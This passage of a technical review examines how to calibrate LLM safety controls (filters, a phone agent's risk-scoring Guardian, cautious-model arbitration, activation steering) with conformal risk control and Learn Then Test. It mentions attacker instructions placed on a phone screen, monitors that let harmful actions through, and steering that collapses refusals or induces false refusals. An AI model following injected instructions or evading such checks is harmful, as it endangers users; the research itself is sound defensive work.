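Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter on small open-weight language models, using prompts that often invite harmful answers. They trained the classifier on the models' activations for 5,000 prompts, with 16 to 24 responses to each. One of the tested models, Llama 3.1 8B, also labelled the responses as safe or unsafe, and the researchers agreed with its labels on 256 of 280 examples. They calibrated the cutoff on the safe responses in a held-out set of 1,000, and the measured rate of unnecessary interventions closely followed the budget.

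The share of responses that the labelling model judged safe rose mainly at large budgets.

| Budget for unnecessary interventions | Safe responses, HH-RLHF prompts | Safe responses, BeaverTails prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 84% | 86% |
| 5% | 83.0% | 86.5% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 85.5% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 90.0% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 92.5% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 95.0% |

The standard errors are between 1.4 and 2.7 percentage points, so the filter had no detectable effect on safety at a 5% budget. The researchers had to let the filter disturb up to 45% of already safe responses to raise the safe share on HH-RLHF from 84% to 93.5%.

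A disturbance is less serious than a refusal because the model still answers. Among responses that were safe without the filter, the researchers found no significant loss of helpfulness. The three rival steering methods they tested altered every response. On a third set of prompts, PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter kept responses closer to the original model's than those methods did but offered no better trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

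The filter also tolerated noise in its estimates. When the researchers added random noise at each token, the filter produced a larger share of safe responses than controlled decoding, which makes safer-looking tokens more likely, in 14 of 15 comparisons. The test measured only safety, however. Noise added after calibration would tend to push more safe responses below the cutoff, so it could still cause more unnecessary interventions than the budget allows.

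In practice, the filter draws up to 40 candidate tokens and keeps the first that passes. If all their estimates are below the cutoff, it uses the candidate with the highest estimate. This fallback was rare at most budgets, but its rate reached about 70% on HH-RLHF at an 85% budget.

The calibrated bound doesn't limit missed harm, because the calibration set contains only safe responses. At the 5% budget, 17% of responses to HH-RLHF prompts were still unsafe, and the guarantee would have held even if more had been. The filter can also make a safe response unsafe, as it did in three of the six examples that Einbinder and colleagues print, which they selected to illustrate both successes and failures.

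An operator could calibrate on unsafe responses too, and choose a cutoff high enough that the filter rarely leaves one untouched, but the replacements might also be unsafe. To measure the remaining harm, the operator would have to generate and label new responses at each cutoff. The loss on a given prompt might then rise and fall as the cutoff changes, because each change can produce a different response.

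### Deciding when a phone agent may act

Conformal risk control can also determine when an AI agent may act without asking. *CORA* (Feng, Du et al., 2026) applies it to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Such an agent might send money to the wrong person or follow instructions that an attacker has placed on the screen. Before each action, a model called the Guardian scores the action's risk from 0 to 1, based on the screen and the user's original goal. The agent proceeds if the score is at most λ. Otherwise, a second model decides whether to abandon the action, ask the user to confirm it or make the agent reconsider.

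The loss is 1 if the action is harmful and the agent carries it out, and 0 otherwise. Raising λ permits more actions, so it never lowers the loss. The researchers choose the largest λ for which the number of harmful permitted actions in the calibration set, plus 1, is at most α(n + 1).

With a 5% budget, the rule set λ to 0.952. In a test on 1,075 held-out actions, the agent carried out 89.95%, and 2.42% of all the actions were both harmful and carried out. Fixed thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9 gave lower rates of executed harm, from 0.56% to 1.86%, and permitted slightly fewer actions. Fixing the threshold at 0.952 without calibration would have given the same result, so calibration did not improve this trade-off, but it does provide a bound on the average loss.

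The bound applies only to the Guardian's decision. In another test at the same threshold, the agent carried out 93.30% of actions, and the harmful actions it carried out made up 5.67% of all actions, which is over budget. If both tests used the same actions, nearly all the additional ones carried out in the second test were harmful. The second test probably included actions that the Guardian had rejected but the other model then let through. To bound the harm from the whole system, the researchers would need to include that model's decisions in the loss.

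Feng and colleagues also tested CORA on 150 harmful phone tasks that people had written separately from the calibration data, so the guarantee did not cover them. With CORA, the agent carried out 80% of steps, and the harmful actions it carried out made up 4.37% of all steps. Without CORA, the agent, AutoGLM, carried out only 44% of steps, and the harmful share was lower, at 3.58%. The researchers call the share of steps carried out the "Goal Achievement Rate", although by their definition it does not measure whether the agent achieved its goals. On 20 harmless tasks from another benchmark, AutoGLM completed 6 without CORA and 8 with it, a difference too small to establish an improvement.

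### Switching between a helpful and a cautious model

A system can pass a difficult decision to a more cautious model instead of blocking an action. In *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), a helpful model called the Primary scores every answer in a fixed list, and the system keeps the answers whose scores are within λ of the highest. If only one answer remains, the system uses it; otherwise, a cautious model called the Guardian chooses among the remaining answers. A larger λ keeps more answers, so the Guardian makes more of the decisions.

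The loss is the Guardian's highest score among all the answers in the list minus its highest score among those kept. Raising λ only adds answers to the kept set, so it can't increase the loss. The operator chooses the smallest λ that satisfies the conformal rule, which leaves the Primary as many decisions as the budget allows.

Overman and Bayati tested this on 3,552 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with two answers. They selected prompts for which annotators had judged one answer more helpful and the other safer. GPT-4.1 acted as the Primary and scored only helpfulness. The Guardian was a rule that picked the answer with the lower human severity label, on a scale from 0 to 3. The reported loss is the chosen answer's severity minus the safer answer's. They calibrated on 500 prompts, tested on another 500 and repeated this 30 times.

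| Setting | Chose the more helpful answer | Average excess severity | Decisions by the Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 51.9% | 0.676 | 0% |
| α = 0.60 | 47.5% | 0.571 | 19.0% |
| α = 0.30 | 32.5% | 0.245 | 71.7% |
| α = 0.10 | 21.4% | 0.080 | 91.8% |
| Guardian only | 15.6% | 0 | 100% |

The average loss stayed within budget at every setting. At α = 0.30, the system chose the more helpful answer only 3.7 percentage points more often than a random mixture of the two models at the same average severity. The Primary's helpfulness judgments were also weak here, matching the annotators' on only about half of these two-way choices.

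Overman and Bayati's formula adds 1 to correct for the unseen case, but excess severity can be as high as 3. With 500 calibration prompts, using 3 would raise the correction only from 0.002 to 0.006, which matters little for budgets of 0.10 or more. With 50 prompts, it would raise the correction from about 0.02 to 0.06, which would matter.

In a second experiment, the Primary was a cheap model and the Guardian an expensive one, and the budget limited the accuracy lost by not always using the expensive model. On TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, the cheap model answered 55.9% correctly and the expensive one 83.3%. With a budget of 10 percentage points, the system answered 76.6% correctly at about two-thirds of the expensive model's cost. Random switching at the same cost was 3.1 points less accurate. At the loosest budget, 25 points, random switching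 was slightly better.

The method needs a fixed list of answers, so it doesn't yet apply to free-form text. The safety experiment gave the Guardian the true severity labels. A deployed Guardian would have to estimate severity, and if the loss used those estimates, the guarantee would limit only the estimated harm.

### Harm among all cases and harm among actions taken

Feng and colleagues' rule limits the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and carried out, a joint rate. The harmful share of the actions carried out is a conditional rate, and it can be much higher. A budget of 1% therefore does not guarantee that, on average, no more than 1% of the agent's autonomous actions are harmful, although Feng and colleagues write that it does.

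Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and carries out 9 harmful ones. The joint rate is 0.9%, within a 1% budget. If the agent carried out 900 actions in total, 1% of them were harmful. If it carried out only 50, 18% were harmful, and the joint rate is still 0.9%. In general,

harmful share of actions taken = (share of all cases that are acted on and harmful) / (share of all cases acted on).

A joint budget of α therefore limits the conditional rate only to α divided by the share of cases acted on.

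The joint and conditional rates differ little when a system acts on most cases. On the 150 harmful phone tasks, they were 4.37% and 5.34%. *NL2RCtrl* (Bayat and Jungers, 2026) shows that the difference can still decide whether a system meets its target. Its system asks a language model to translate a written instruction for a vehicle into a logical formula, and builds a controller that makes the vehicle obey it. Because the model may misread the instruction, the system asks it ten times, groups equivalent formulas and requires the controller to satisfy all of the k most frequent versions. Conformal risk control selects k. The loss is 1 if the system issues a controller that is not logically guaranteed to do what the user intended.

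Combining more formulas can make a controller impossible to build. Once the system has failed to build one at some k, it therefore abstains at every larger k. Without this rule, the system might abstain at one k and issue a wrong controller at the next, and the loss would not be monotone.

Bayat and Jungers state that their guarantee is joint. The last column below divides the joint rate by the share of instructions for which the system issued a controller.

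| Budget α | Controller issued without assurance, share of all instructions | Controller issued | Share without assurance among those issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | – |
| 15% | 13.49% | 84.55% | 16.0% |
| 20% | 16.40% | 86.33% | 19.0% |
| 25% | 22.89% | 89.54% | 25.6% |

At budgets of 15% and 25%, the joint rate was within the budget but the conditional rate exceeded it. At 10%, the system met the budget by never issuing a controller.

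Making a system more cautious can raise the conditional rate. In Overman and Bayati's safety experiment, the Guardian always picked the less severe of two answers, so all the excess severity came from prompts the Primary decided. When the Primary decided every prompt, the average excess was 0.68. At α = 0.30, it decided 28% of prompts, with an average excess of 0.87, and at α = 0.10, it decided 8%, with an average of 0.98. The stricter settings left the Primary only the prompts for which its estimated difference in helpfulness was largest. Because the researchers had selected prompts whose more helpful answer was less safe, these were probably the prompts on which the Primary most reliably chose the harmful answer.

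Conformal risk control cannot directly bound the conditional rate, the share of the system's actions that are harmful, because that rate is a ratio and not an average of per-case losses. An operator who wants the rate to be at most β can score each case as 0 if the system does not act, 1 − β if it takes a harmful action and −β if it takes a harmless one. The conditional rate is at most β exactly when the average score is at most 0. But raising the threshold can move this score up or down, so the operator needs a method that doesn't require the loss to move in only one direction.

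### Limiting the worst outputs

An average can also be low when a few outputs are extreme. Suppose 980 of 1,000 responses have a toxicity of 0 and the other 20 have a toxicity of 1. The average is 0.02. The 95th percentile is 0, so a limit on that percentile would not reveal the problem either. The average over the worst 5% of responses is 0.4. This measure is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which analysts also use for financial losses.

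Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, set a filter's cutoff to limit CVaR. For each prompt, the language model writes several candidate responses, and an automatic scorer rates their toxicity. The filter keeps responses scoring at or below λ, and the system declines to answer if none remains. People also rate every candidate in a calibration set. The loss on each prompt is the worst human rating among the responses kept. Raising λ can only add responses, so it never lowers the loss. The operator can show the user any response that passes, because the loss is based on the worst one.

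The proof of conformal risk control doesn't apply to CVaR, because CVaR is not an average of losses over all cases. Chen and colleagues estimate the CVaR at each cutoff and add a margin for sampling error. They start at the strictest cutoff and raise λ as long as the estimate plus the margin stays within α. This guarantees with high probability that the CVaR is at most α, however much the automatic scorer and the human raters disagree. But the margin relies on a normal approximation, so the stated confidence is exact only in the limit of a large calibration set. Chen and colleagues also describe more conservative margins that use confidence bounds on the whole distribution of losses.

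The calibration set may also need to be large because the average over the worst 5% of prompts depends on only 25 prompts in a set of 500.

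## How errors respond to steering strength

Conformal risk control suits refusal thresholds and output filters because raising the cutoff can change each decision in only one direction. Steering lacks this property, since each coefficient λ changes the activations that produce the model's reply. A model that refuses a request at one strength may not refuse it at a higher one.

### The theory of steering strength

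Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a simplified language model whose vocabulary divides into equal groups of tokens, one per concept. Every text contains tokens from a single concept, and a token is more likely to follow text of its own concept than other text. The model stores a vector for each text, which can take any value, instead of computing it through many layers as a real model would. A matrix then turns that vector into next-token probabilities. The researchers assume that training has fitted these probabilities perfectly.

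To steer towards a target concept, they add λ times the usual difference of averages, here between texts about the concept and other texts. Let p(z) be the probability of token z before steering. Let M(z) be the average log-probability of z after the texts about the concept, minus its average after the other texts. Steering then makes the probability of z proportional to

p(z) × e^(λM(z)).

Tokens of the target concept have a positive M, and all other tokens have an M of zero or less. A token gains probability as long as its M exceeds the average M of the tokens the model is likely to produce. But this average rises with λ, because steering moves probability towards tokens with a high M. Most tokens therefore gain probability at first and then lose it, and only those with the highest M keep gaining.

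Suppose a model can begin its reply with "Sure" (M = 0), "Sorry" (M = 2) or "Illegal" (M = 3), and the last two belong to the target concept. The rounded probabilities are as follows.

| λ | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "Illegal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 53% | 39% |
| 4 | under 1% | 15% | 84% |

The target concept's total probability rises at every step, although "Sorry" becomes less likely after λ = 2. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in their model, this total always rises with λ along an S-shaped curve. A developer who counted only replies beginning with "Sorry" would instead see the count rise and then fall.

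They also calculate how steering affects cross-entropy, which measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text. For small λ, cross-entropy rises by ½λ² times the variance of M among the likely next tokens, averaged over texts. Very weak steering therefore barely raises cross-entropy, but doubling a small λ quadruples the increase.

Real language models rescale their activations to a standard size before producing an output, so at very large λ they behave differently from the simplified model. As λ grows, the added vector becomes so much larger than the original activation that the rescaled result depends only on the steering direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the output then stops depending on the prompt, so in that limit the model would refuse harmful and harmless requests equally often.

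They tested these predictions on eleven models with 9 million to 8 billion parameters. Cross-entropy rose on both sides of λ = 0 and levelled off at extreme values, as predicted. To measure the presence of concepts such as joy and evil, they sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts at every strength and had another language model judge each one. Most curves were S-shaped, but some dipped when the steered model began to produce punctuation. One curve for "evil" had an early spike because the judge accepted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil.

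The judge had instructions to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. A reply that only repeated "illegal" could pass a similar test for refusal. The curves therefore support the theory's account of concept presence, but they don't show that stronger steering produces more correct refusals.

### Measured refusal rates

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured refusals directly in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands. The researchers looked for features that were active while a model refused a hacking request, and chose the one that worked best for steering. They then added λ times its direction at one layer of two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B.

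As λ increased, refusals of unsafe requests rose to a peak at a λ of about 0.3 to 0.5, then collapsed to near zero. Refusals of safe requests rose too. The table gives the rates for Qwen3-4B without steering and at the strengths the researchers selected.

| Prompt set | Unsafe requests refused, unsteered | Steered | Safe requests refused, unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 68.5% | 95.0% | 3.2% | 51.6% |
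| WildGuard | 40.5% | 54.9% | 4.4% | 30.7% |
| Mixed | 76.0% | 93.0% | 0.8% | 28.5% |

XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which superficially resemble unsafe requests. Steering made Qwen3-4B refuse 53 more of the unsafe prompts and 121 more of the safe ones. The smaller model responded less strongly, but its false-refusal rate still reached at least 9.6% on every prompt set. The researchers chose the range of λ after seeing results on these prompt sets, so the steered rates may look slightly better than they would on new prompts.

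He and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains any of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A helpful answer that includes "I can't" therefore counts as a refusal, and gibberish does not. This matters most at high strengths, where refusals collapse. The researchers attribute the collapse to disruption of the model's reasoning, and a disrupted model may be giving useless replies to unsafe requests rather than harmful ones. Steering with a randomly chosen feature cut Qwen3-4B's refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts from 68.5% to 2.3%, which also suggests that disruption alone can remove the phrases. Phrase-matched refusals rise and then fall as strength increases, but the amount of usable harmful information might follow a different curve.

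A collapse can also appear when a judge reads the whole reply. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed coefficients of 1 and 1.5 on six models, using GPT-4.1 to judge whether each reply showed the target behaviour. On the open-ended refusal test, the larger coefficient did worse on four of the six models. For Llama 3.2 1B, a coefficient of 1 corrected a net 73% of the replies that had lacked the target behaviour, while 1.5 corrected only 5%. In the paper's printed example from this test, the target behaviour was answering a question about obtaining amphetamines, so a corrected reply was one that complied.

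These curves rule out a direct use of conformal risk control. For a loss that rises with λ, such as false refusals, it picks the largest λ that meets the budget. If false refusals fall again once the model stops writing sensible replies, the model could be useless at that λ. Searching only below the peak of the average curve doesn't solve the problem, because the proof requires the loss on every case to move in one direction as λ increases. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory, a token's probability peaks at a different λ for each prompt, so some prompts may have passed their peak while the average is still rising.

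### Amplifying a model's tendency to abstain

Steering can also strengthen signals that a model already produces. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models admit that a question has no available answer. It distinguishes false commitment (answering an unanswerable question) from false abstention (declining an answerable one). These errors resemble missed harms and false refusals, although neither concerns harmful requests.

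In ten models from five families, they identified components (attention heads and other processing units within the layers) that push the model towards answering or abstaining. They fitted a gate for each candidate component that could scale the component's output down to zero. They selected the components whose gates stayed open, or stayed closed, when the fitting procedure pushed them the other way. They then multiplied the selected components' outputs by λ, so the model is unchanged at λ = 1 rather than at λ = 0.

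Tripling the abstention components' outputs reduced false commitment from 29.6% to 19.7% on average, but raised false abstention from 32.0% to 41.5%. Tripling the commitment components' outputs had the opposite effect. The effects of the two interventions diverged at higher multipliers. The averages below come from the rates that Nguyen and colleagues report for each model.

| Multiplier λ | False commitment, abstention components amplified | False abstention, commitment components amplified |
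|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| 2 | 24.0% | 27.9% |
| 3 | 19.7% | 21.0% |
| 10 | 26.4% | 5.9% |
| 100 | 26.5% | 1.5% |

At a multiplier of 100, false commitment was within about two percentage points of its original level in eight of the ten models, but it stayed well below that level in the two Gemma models. Single models also show reversals that are not visible in the averages. In Llama 3.2 3B, false abstention fell from 41.6% to 36.3% at a multiplier of 1.5, rose to 41.3% at 2.5, and fell to 34.4% at 3.

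For these sweeps, the researchers amplified components only on questions the model had originally got wrong, so the rates in the table cannot rise above their starting values. A return to baseline means nearly all the original errors came back. The table would not show new errors on other questions.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to the same rescaling that limits the effect of an added vector, because once a component's output dominates the activation, multiplying it further changes almost nothing. They conclude that the abstention components can correct a decision but are too weak to guarantee abstention by themselves.

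The way the error is measured may also help explain why false commitment rises and false abstention falls at high multipliers in most of the models. The test compares the model's highest score for any of 17 abstention tokens, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", with its highest score for any other token, without generating a reply. If another token scores at least as high, the model counts as answering. This test agreed with full replies 97.6% of the time in the ordinary models. But a badly disrupted model could favour a meaningless token, which would also count as answering, and so raise false commitment and lower false abstention.

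### Why coefficients are not comparable

The coefficients used by He and colleagues (0.3), Vogels and colleagues (1.5) and Nguyen and colleagues (3) are not directly comparable, because they describe different operations on vectors of different lengths. Even with a single method, the same coefficient can be weak at one layer and overwhelming at another. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, explain this by separating an activation's length, or norm, from its direction.

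Let r be the activation's norm and c the cosine of its angle with the steering direction v. Write ‖v‖ for the norm of v, and let ρ = λ‖v‖/r. Adding λv changes the cosine to

(c + ρ) / √(1 + 2cρ + ρ²)

and multiplies the norm by √(1 + 2cρ + ρ²). Both effects depend on the length of the added vector relative to the activation's norm, not on λ alone. Suppose the added vector has length 10 and is perpendicular to the original activation. If the activation's norm is 10, the cosine rises from 0 to 0.71 and the norm grows by 41%. If the norm is 100, the cosine rises only to 0.10 and the norm grows by 0.5%.

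Relative strength is therefore a more comparable measure. It is λ‖v‖ divided by the typical activation norm at that layer, such as the median norm over a sample of prompts. At a relative strength of 0.1, the added vector is a tenth as long as a typical activation.

This describes individual prompts less well the more their norms vary. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, measured norms at the last token of each prompt in four models and found standard deviations of 2.5% to 7.3% of the layer's mean. With so little variation, one relative strength would mean nearly the same thing for every prompt. Aparin and Gaintseva found much larger variation in Gemma than in Llama and Qwen models at most layers, so a single figure is less informative for Gemma.

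The norm also has effects of its own. Aparin and Gaintseva trained simple classifiers to recognise concepts such as sentiment and toxicity from activations in seven models. Classifiers given only the direction did about as well as those given the whole activation, while those given only the norm did little better than chance. But when they rotated activations to a cosine of 0.7 with the concept, letting the norm grow by 20% instead of holding it fixed reduced perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy) on ordinary text by a factor of up to 1.8, with little change in the steering effect. They therefore recommend setting the angle and the norm separately.

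Within one model and layer, switching from λ to relative strength only relabels the settings, so it cannot make a non-monotone error monotone. Using relative strength helps a developer choose a sensible range of candidate settings and compare experiments. But an error rate measured at a relative strength of 0.1 in one model doesn't apply to another, because the same change of angle can affect the two models' behaviour differently.

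### Setting the strength for each input

Since prompts respond differently, several methods calculate a separate λ for each input. Vogels and colleagues propose in-distribution steering, which uses the strongest steering that keeps the activation within a normal range. To set that range, they collect activations from prompts on which the model already shows the target behaviour and reduce them to a few main dimensions. They then measure each activation's distance from the centre, scaled by the data's spread in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). The range extends to the 95th percentile of these distances.

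For a new activation, the squared distance is a quadratic function of λ, so the largest λ that keeps the activation inside the boundary is a root of a quadratic equation. If no λ brings the activation inside, the method uses the λ that brings it closest.

Vogels and colleagues score steering by the net share of wrong answers it corrects. If steering does more harm than good, the score is negative and gives the net share of right answers it makes wrong. Across six models and seven tests with single-token answers, their method averaged 0.38, compared with 0.15 for a fixed coefficient of 1 and 0.20 for 1.5. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it made a net 49% of Qwen2.5 7B's correct answers wrong. The 95% figure describes where activations from the target class lie, not the share of steered answers that will be right.

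Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PIXEL*, take the opposite approach and use the weakest steering that achieves a chosen alignment. If a is the activation's component along a steering direction of length 1, and B is the length of the remainder, the smallest λ that gives a cosine of at least s is

max(0, Bs/√(1 − s²) − a).

The smallest sufficient λ can still be large. Yu and colleagues used values of 0.85 and 0.9 for s. If an activation were perpendicular to the steering direction, the added vector would have to be 1.6 or 2.1 times as long as the activation, respectively.

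On a test of unsafe requests, this rule gave Qwen2 7B a refusal score of 0.66, against 0.42 for a fixed coefficient of 1 and 0.38 without steering. For Llama 3 8B, the scores were 0.53, 0.49 and 0.49. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the adaptive rule, because the researchers did not tune the fixed coefficient for each model.

Yu and colleagues also prove two guarantees, but both concern the cosine, so a model could satisfy them and still answer every harmful request. The first is that the cosine always reaches s, which follows from how the method calculates λ. The second uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, to limit how far the average margin above s in a sample can differ from the population average. With 200 independent samples and 95% confidence, the limit is about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

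Dalili and colleagues' method, COBRAS, rotates activations away from examples of undesired behaviour and towards examples of desired behaviour. It steers less when an activation already points in the desired direction. A "support gate" also weakens or disables steering when a prompt is unlike the examples used to build the method. The gate measures this by the percentile of the prompt's unfamiliarity score among those of held-out reference prompts. The aim is to preserve abilities that steering often damages, such as solving mathematics problems, and Dalili and colleagues report that COBRAS largely preserves them in four models.

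The gate's percentile resembles a conformal p-value. If the gate switched steering off only when that p-value was at most α, it would limit how often ordinary prompts go unsteered, but this would not limit the steered model's error rate. In a safety application, the gate could also leave an unusual harmful request unsteered.

None of these three rules bounds an error rate by itself, because none uses observed errors to choose the strength. MERA, a comparison method in Vogels and colleagues' tests, does calibrate against measured error. But each rule has an adjustable number, such as the distance boundary for in-distribution steering or the cosine s for PIXEL. A developer can keep the rest of the method fixed, treat that number as λ, and measure false refusals and missed harms at each value. Those errors may still both rise and fall as λ increases. Yu and colleagues varied s from 0.6 to 1.0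 on tests of truthfulness and bias, and report that very low values steered too weakly while very high ones risked degrading the output.

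## Testing candidate strengths when errors can rise and fall

When a steered model's errors both rise and fall as λ increases, an operator can't assume that a setting is safe because a neighbouring setting is, but can test each candidate strength separately. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that does this and gives a high-probability guarantee whatever the shape of the error curve.

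### How Learn Then Test works

1. Before looking at the calibration data, the operator fixes N candidate strengths, an error budget α and a failure probability δ.
2. For each candidate, the operator sets up a null hypothesis that its true risk is greater than α.
3. The operator runs the measure at every candidate strength on the calibration cases and calculates a p-value for each null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the p-value is at most u with probability at most u, for any u between 0 and 1. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the strength is within budget.
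4. The operator rejects null hypotheses by a rule that limits the chance of even one wrong rejection to δ. Each rejection certifies a strength.
5. The operator deploys any certified strength, or none if the tests certify none.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified strength has a risk of at most α. The operator can therefore pick the certified strength that does best on some other measure, even if that measure comes from the same calibration data. The candidates don't have to be values of a single number, so they can also be safety prompts or combinations of layers and coefficients. The guarantee requires the calibration cases to be independent draws from one population. For steering, the third step takes a lot of computation, because the model has to write new replies at every strength. For a refusal threshold, one score per case is enough to evaluate every candidate.

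For errors that either happen or don't, the p-value is a binomial probability. If a strength makes k errors on n cases, its p-value is the probability that a binomial variable with n trials and success probability α is at most k. For losses that can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the operator needs an inequality that holds for every distribution. Hoeffding's inequality gives

p = exp(−2n(α − r)²)

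when the average calibration loss r is below α. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend a sharper formula, the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value. For r below α, it is the smaller of

exp(−n[r log(r/α) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − α))])

and e times the probability that the binomial variable is at most nr, rounded up.

The simplest correction for multiple tests, the Bonferroni correction, certifies a strength only if its p-value is at most δ/N. Each unsafe strength then has at most a δ/N chance of passing, and there are at most N unsafe strengths, so the chance that any passes is at most δ. The threshold becomes strict when N is large.

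Fixed sequence testing avoids dividing δ. The operator chooses an order in advance, tests one strength at a time against the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify an unsafe strength only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. The operator can also start from several points in the order and divide δ among them.

An operator usually wants to limit both false refusals and missed harms. The null hypothesis for each strength is then that it exceeds at least one of the error budgets, and the p-value for this hypothesis is the largest of the p-values for the separate errors. This is valid because, if a strength exceeds the budget for one error, such as missed harms, that error's p-value is rarely small, and the largest p-value is at least as high. The operator doesn't have to divide δ between the errors.

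### An invented example

Suppose an operator tests five steering coefficients on 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts. The budgets are 5% for false refusals and 10% for missed harms, and δ is 0.05. The counts below are invented, and the p-values are binomial probabilities.

| λ | False refusals | p-value | Missed harms | p-value | Larger p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | under 0.0001 | 190 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
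| 2 | 18 | under 0.0001 | 120 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 29 | 0.0007 | 70 | 0.0006 | 0.0007 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.79 | 60 | under 0.0001 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 120 | 1.00 | 95 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

With five candidates, the Bonferroni cutoff is 0.05/5 = 0.01, so the tests certify only λ = 3. At λ = 5, the measured rate of missed harm is 9.5%, within budget, but a strength with a true rate of 10% would have a measured rate of 9.5% or lower about a third of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that λ = 5 meets the budget, even before considering false refusals.

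The choice of p-value formula also matters. At λ = 3, Hoeffding's inequality gives p-values of 0.41 for false refusals and 0.17 for missed harms, so it certifies nothing. It allows for losses that vary as much as possible, but errors that occur about 5% of the time vary much less. The Hoeffding–Bentkus formula accounts for this, and the larger of its two p-values is 0.002, which is low enough to certify λ = 3.

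Fixed sequence testing certifies nothing here if the operator starts with the weakest steering, λ = 1, because the model misses 19% of harmful prompts and the procedure stops at the first test. Starting with the strongest steering, λ = 5, also fails because it causes too many false refusals. Starting at λ = 3 would work, but the operator can't choose it from this table because the proof requires an order that doesn't depend on the test data.

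### Learning the order from separate data

Pareto testing solves this by learning the order from separate data. In *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) split the calibration set in two. On one part, they measure every error they want to limit and every quantity they want to improve, such as running cost. They keep the settings on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no other setting beats on every measure, and sort them by estimated p-value, lowest first. They then run fixed sequence testing on the other part and choose the certified setting that does best on the quantities they want to improve.

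In the invented example, λ = 5 would be dropped because λ = 3 makes fewer errors of both kinds. The remaining candidates would be tested in the order 3, 4, 2, 1. Suppose the operator keeps 500 prompts of each kind for the tests, and λ = 3 makes 15 false refusals and misses 35 harms. The larger p-value is about 0.02, which passes a first test against the full δ of 0.05 but would fail the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.01. However, splitting the data raises the p-value, which was 0.0007 with all the prompts. With only five candidates, Bonferroni on the full set is the better choice.

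Pareto testing helps more when there are many settings. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues used it to reduce the computation of BERT on five text classification tasks. Three thresholds controlled which tokens, attention heads and layers the model could skip, giving 6,480 combinations. With δ = 0.1, Bonferroni would require a p-value below about 0.000015. They looked for the setting that needed the least computation while keeping the loss of accuracy within a chosen limit. Pareto testing found settings that needed less computation than those found by the other methods with guarantees, at every limit and on every task they tested. One of those methods also learned its order from separate data but sorted by p-value alone, so it often tested settings that were equally accurate but needed more computation. Choosing the setting with the least computation that met the limit on the calibration data,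 with no correction, exceeded the limit more often than δ allowed.

### When no strength meets both budgets

Sometimes the tests don't certify any strength. The measure may not meet both budgets at any strength, or the calibration set may be too small to show that it does.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, which describes a failure detector for robots. The detector reads the internal activations of the model that controls the robot and raises an alarm when a failure score reaches a threshold. They set one limit on false alarms during successful episodes and another on early misses, which are failed episodes with no alarm by the time the failure begins. At each of 181 thresholds, they computed a binomial p-value for each limit and kept the larger one. They then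 ran fixed sequence testing from 40 starting points with δ = 0.1, which gave each start a cutoff of 0.1/40 = 0.0025.

They repeated this in 14 simulation runs with different training tasks. Learn Then Test certified no threshold in 4 to 7 of them, depending on the targets. Whenever it did certify one, both error rates met their targets on new episodes of the same tasks. A conformal ranking rule always returned a threshold but met its false-alarm target in only 57% to 71% of runs. The comparison somewhat favours Learn Then Test, because the ranking rule's guarantee holds only on average and individual runs can exceed the target. They also reported, for each false-alarm limit, the highest detection target that Learn Then Test could certify in at least half the runs, so certification could fail in at most seven. More demanding targets would have led to more failures.

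In their physical robot experiment, the calibration sets were too small to certify any detector. Each contained only 12 to 14 successful episodes. With a 30% limit on the false alarm rate, even a detector with no false alarms in 14 episodes would have a p-value of 0.7¹⁴, or about 0.007, which is above the cutoff of 0.0025.

The measured rates help an operator tell the two causes apart. If a strength has error rates well below both budgets but a high p-value, more calibration data may be enough to certify it. If every strength clearly exceeds at least one budget, the operator has to improve the measure, add human review or accept a looser budget. In the invented example without λ = 3, a new candidate between 2 and 4 would also be worth trying. If the operator chooses a new budget or candidate after seeing the results, they need fresh calibration data, because the stated confidence applies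 only to choices made in advance.

### Why plain conformal risk control can fail

Learn Then Test gives a high-probability guarantee, which can be more than an operator needs. Several papers from 2026 extend the average guarantee of conformal risk control to losses that rise and fall. Each adds an error term that depends on how the operator searches for the setting.

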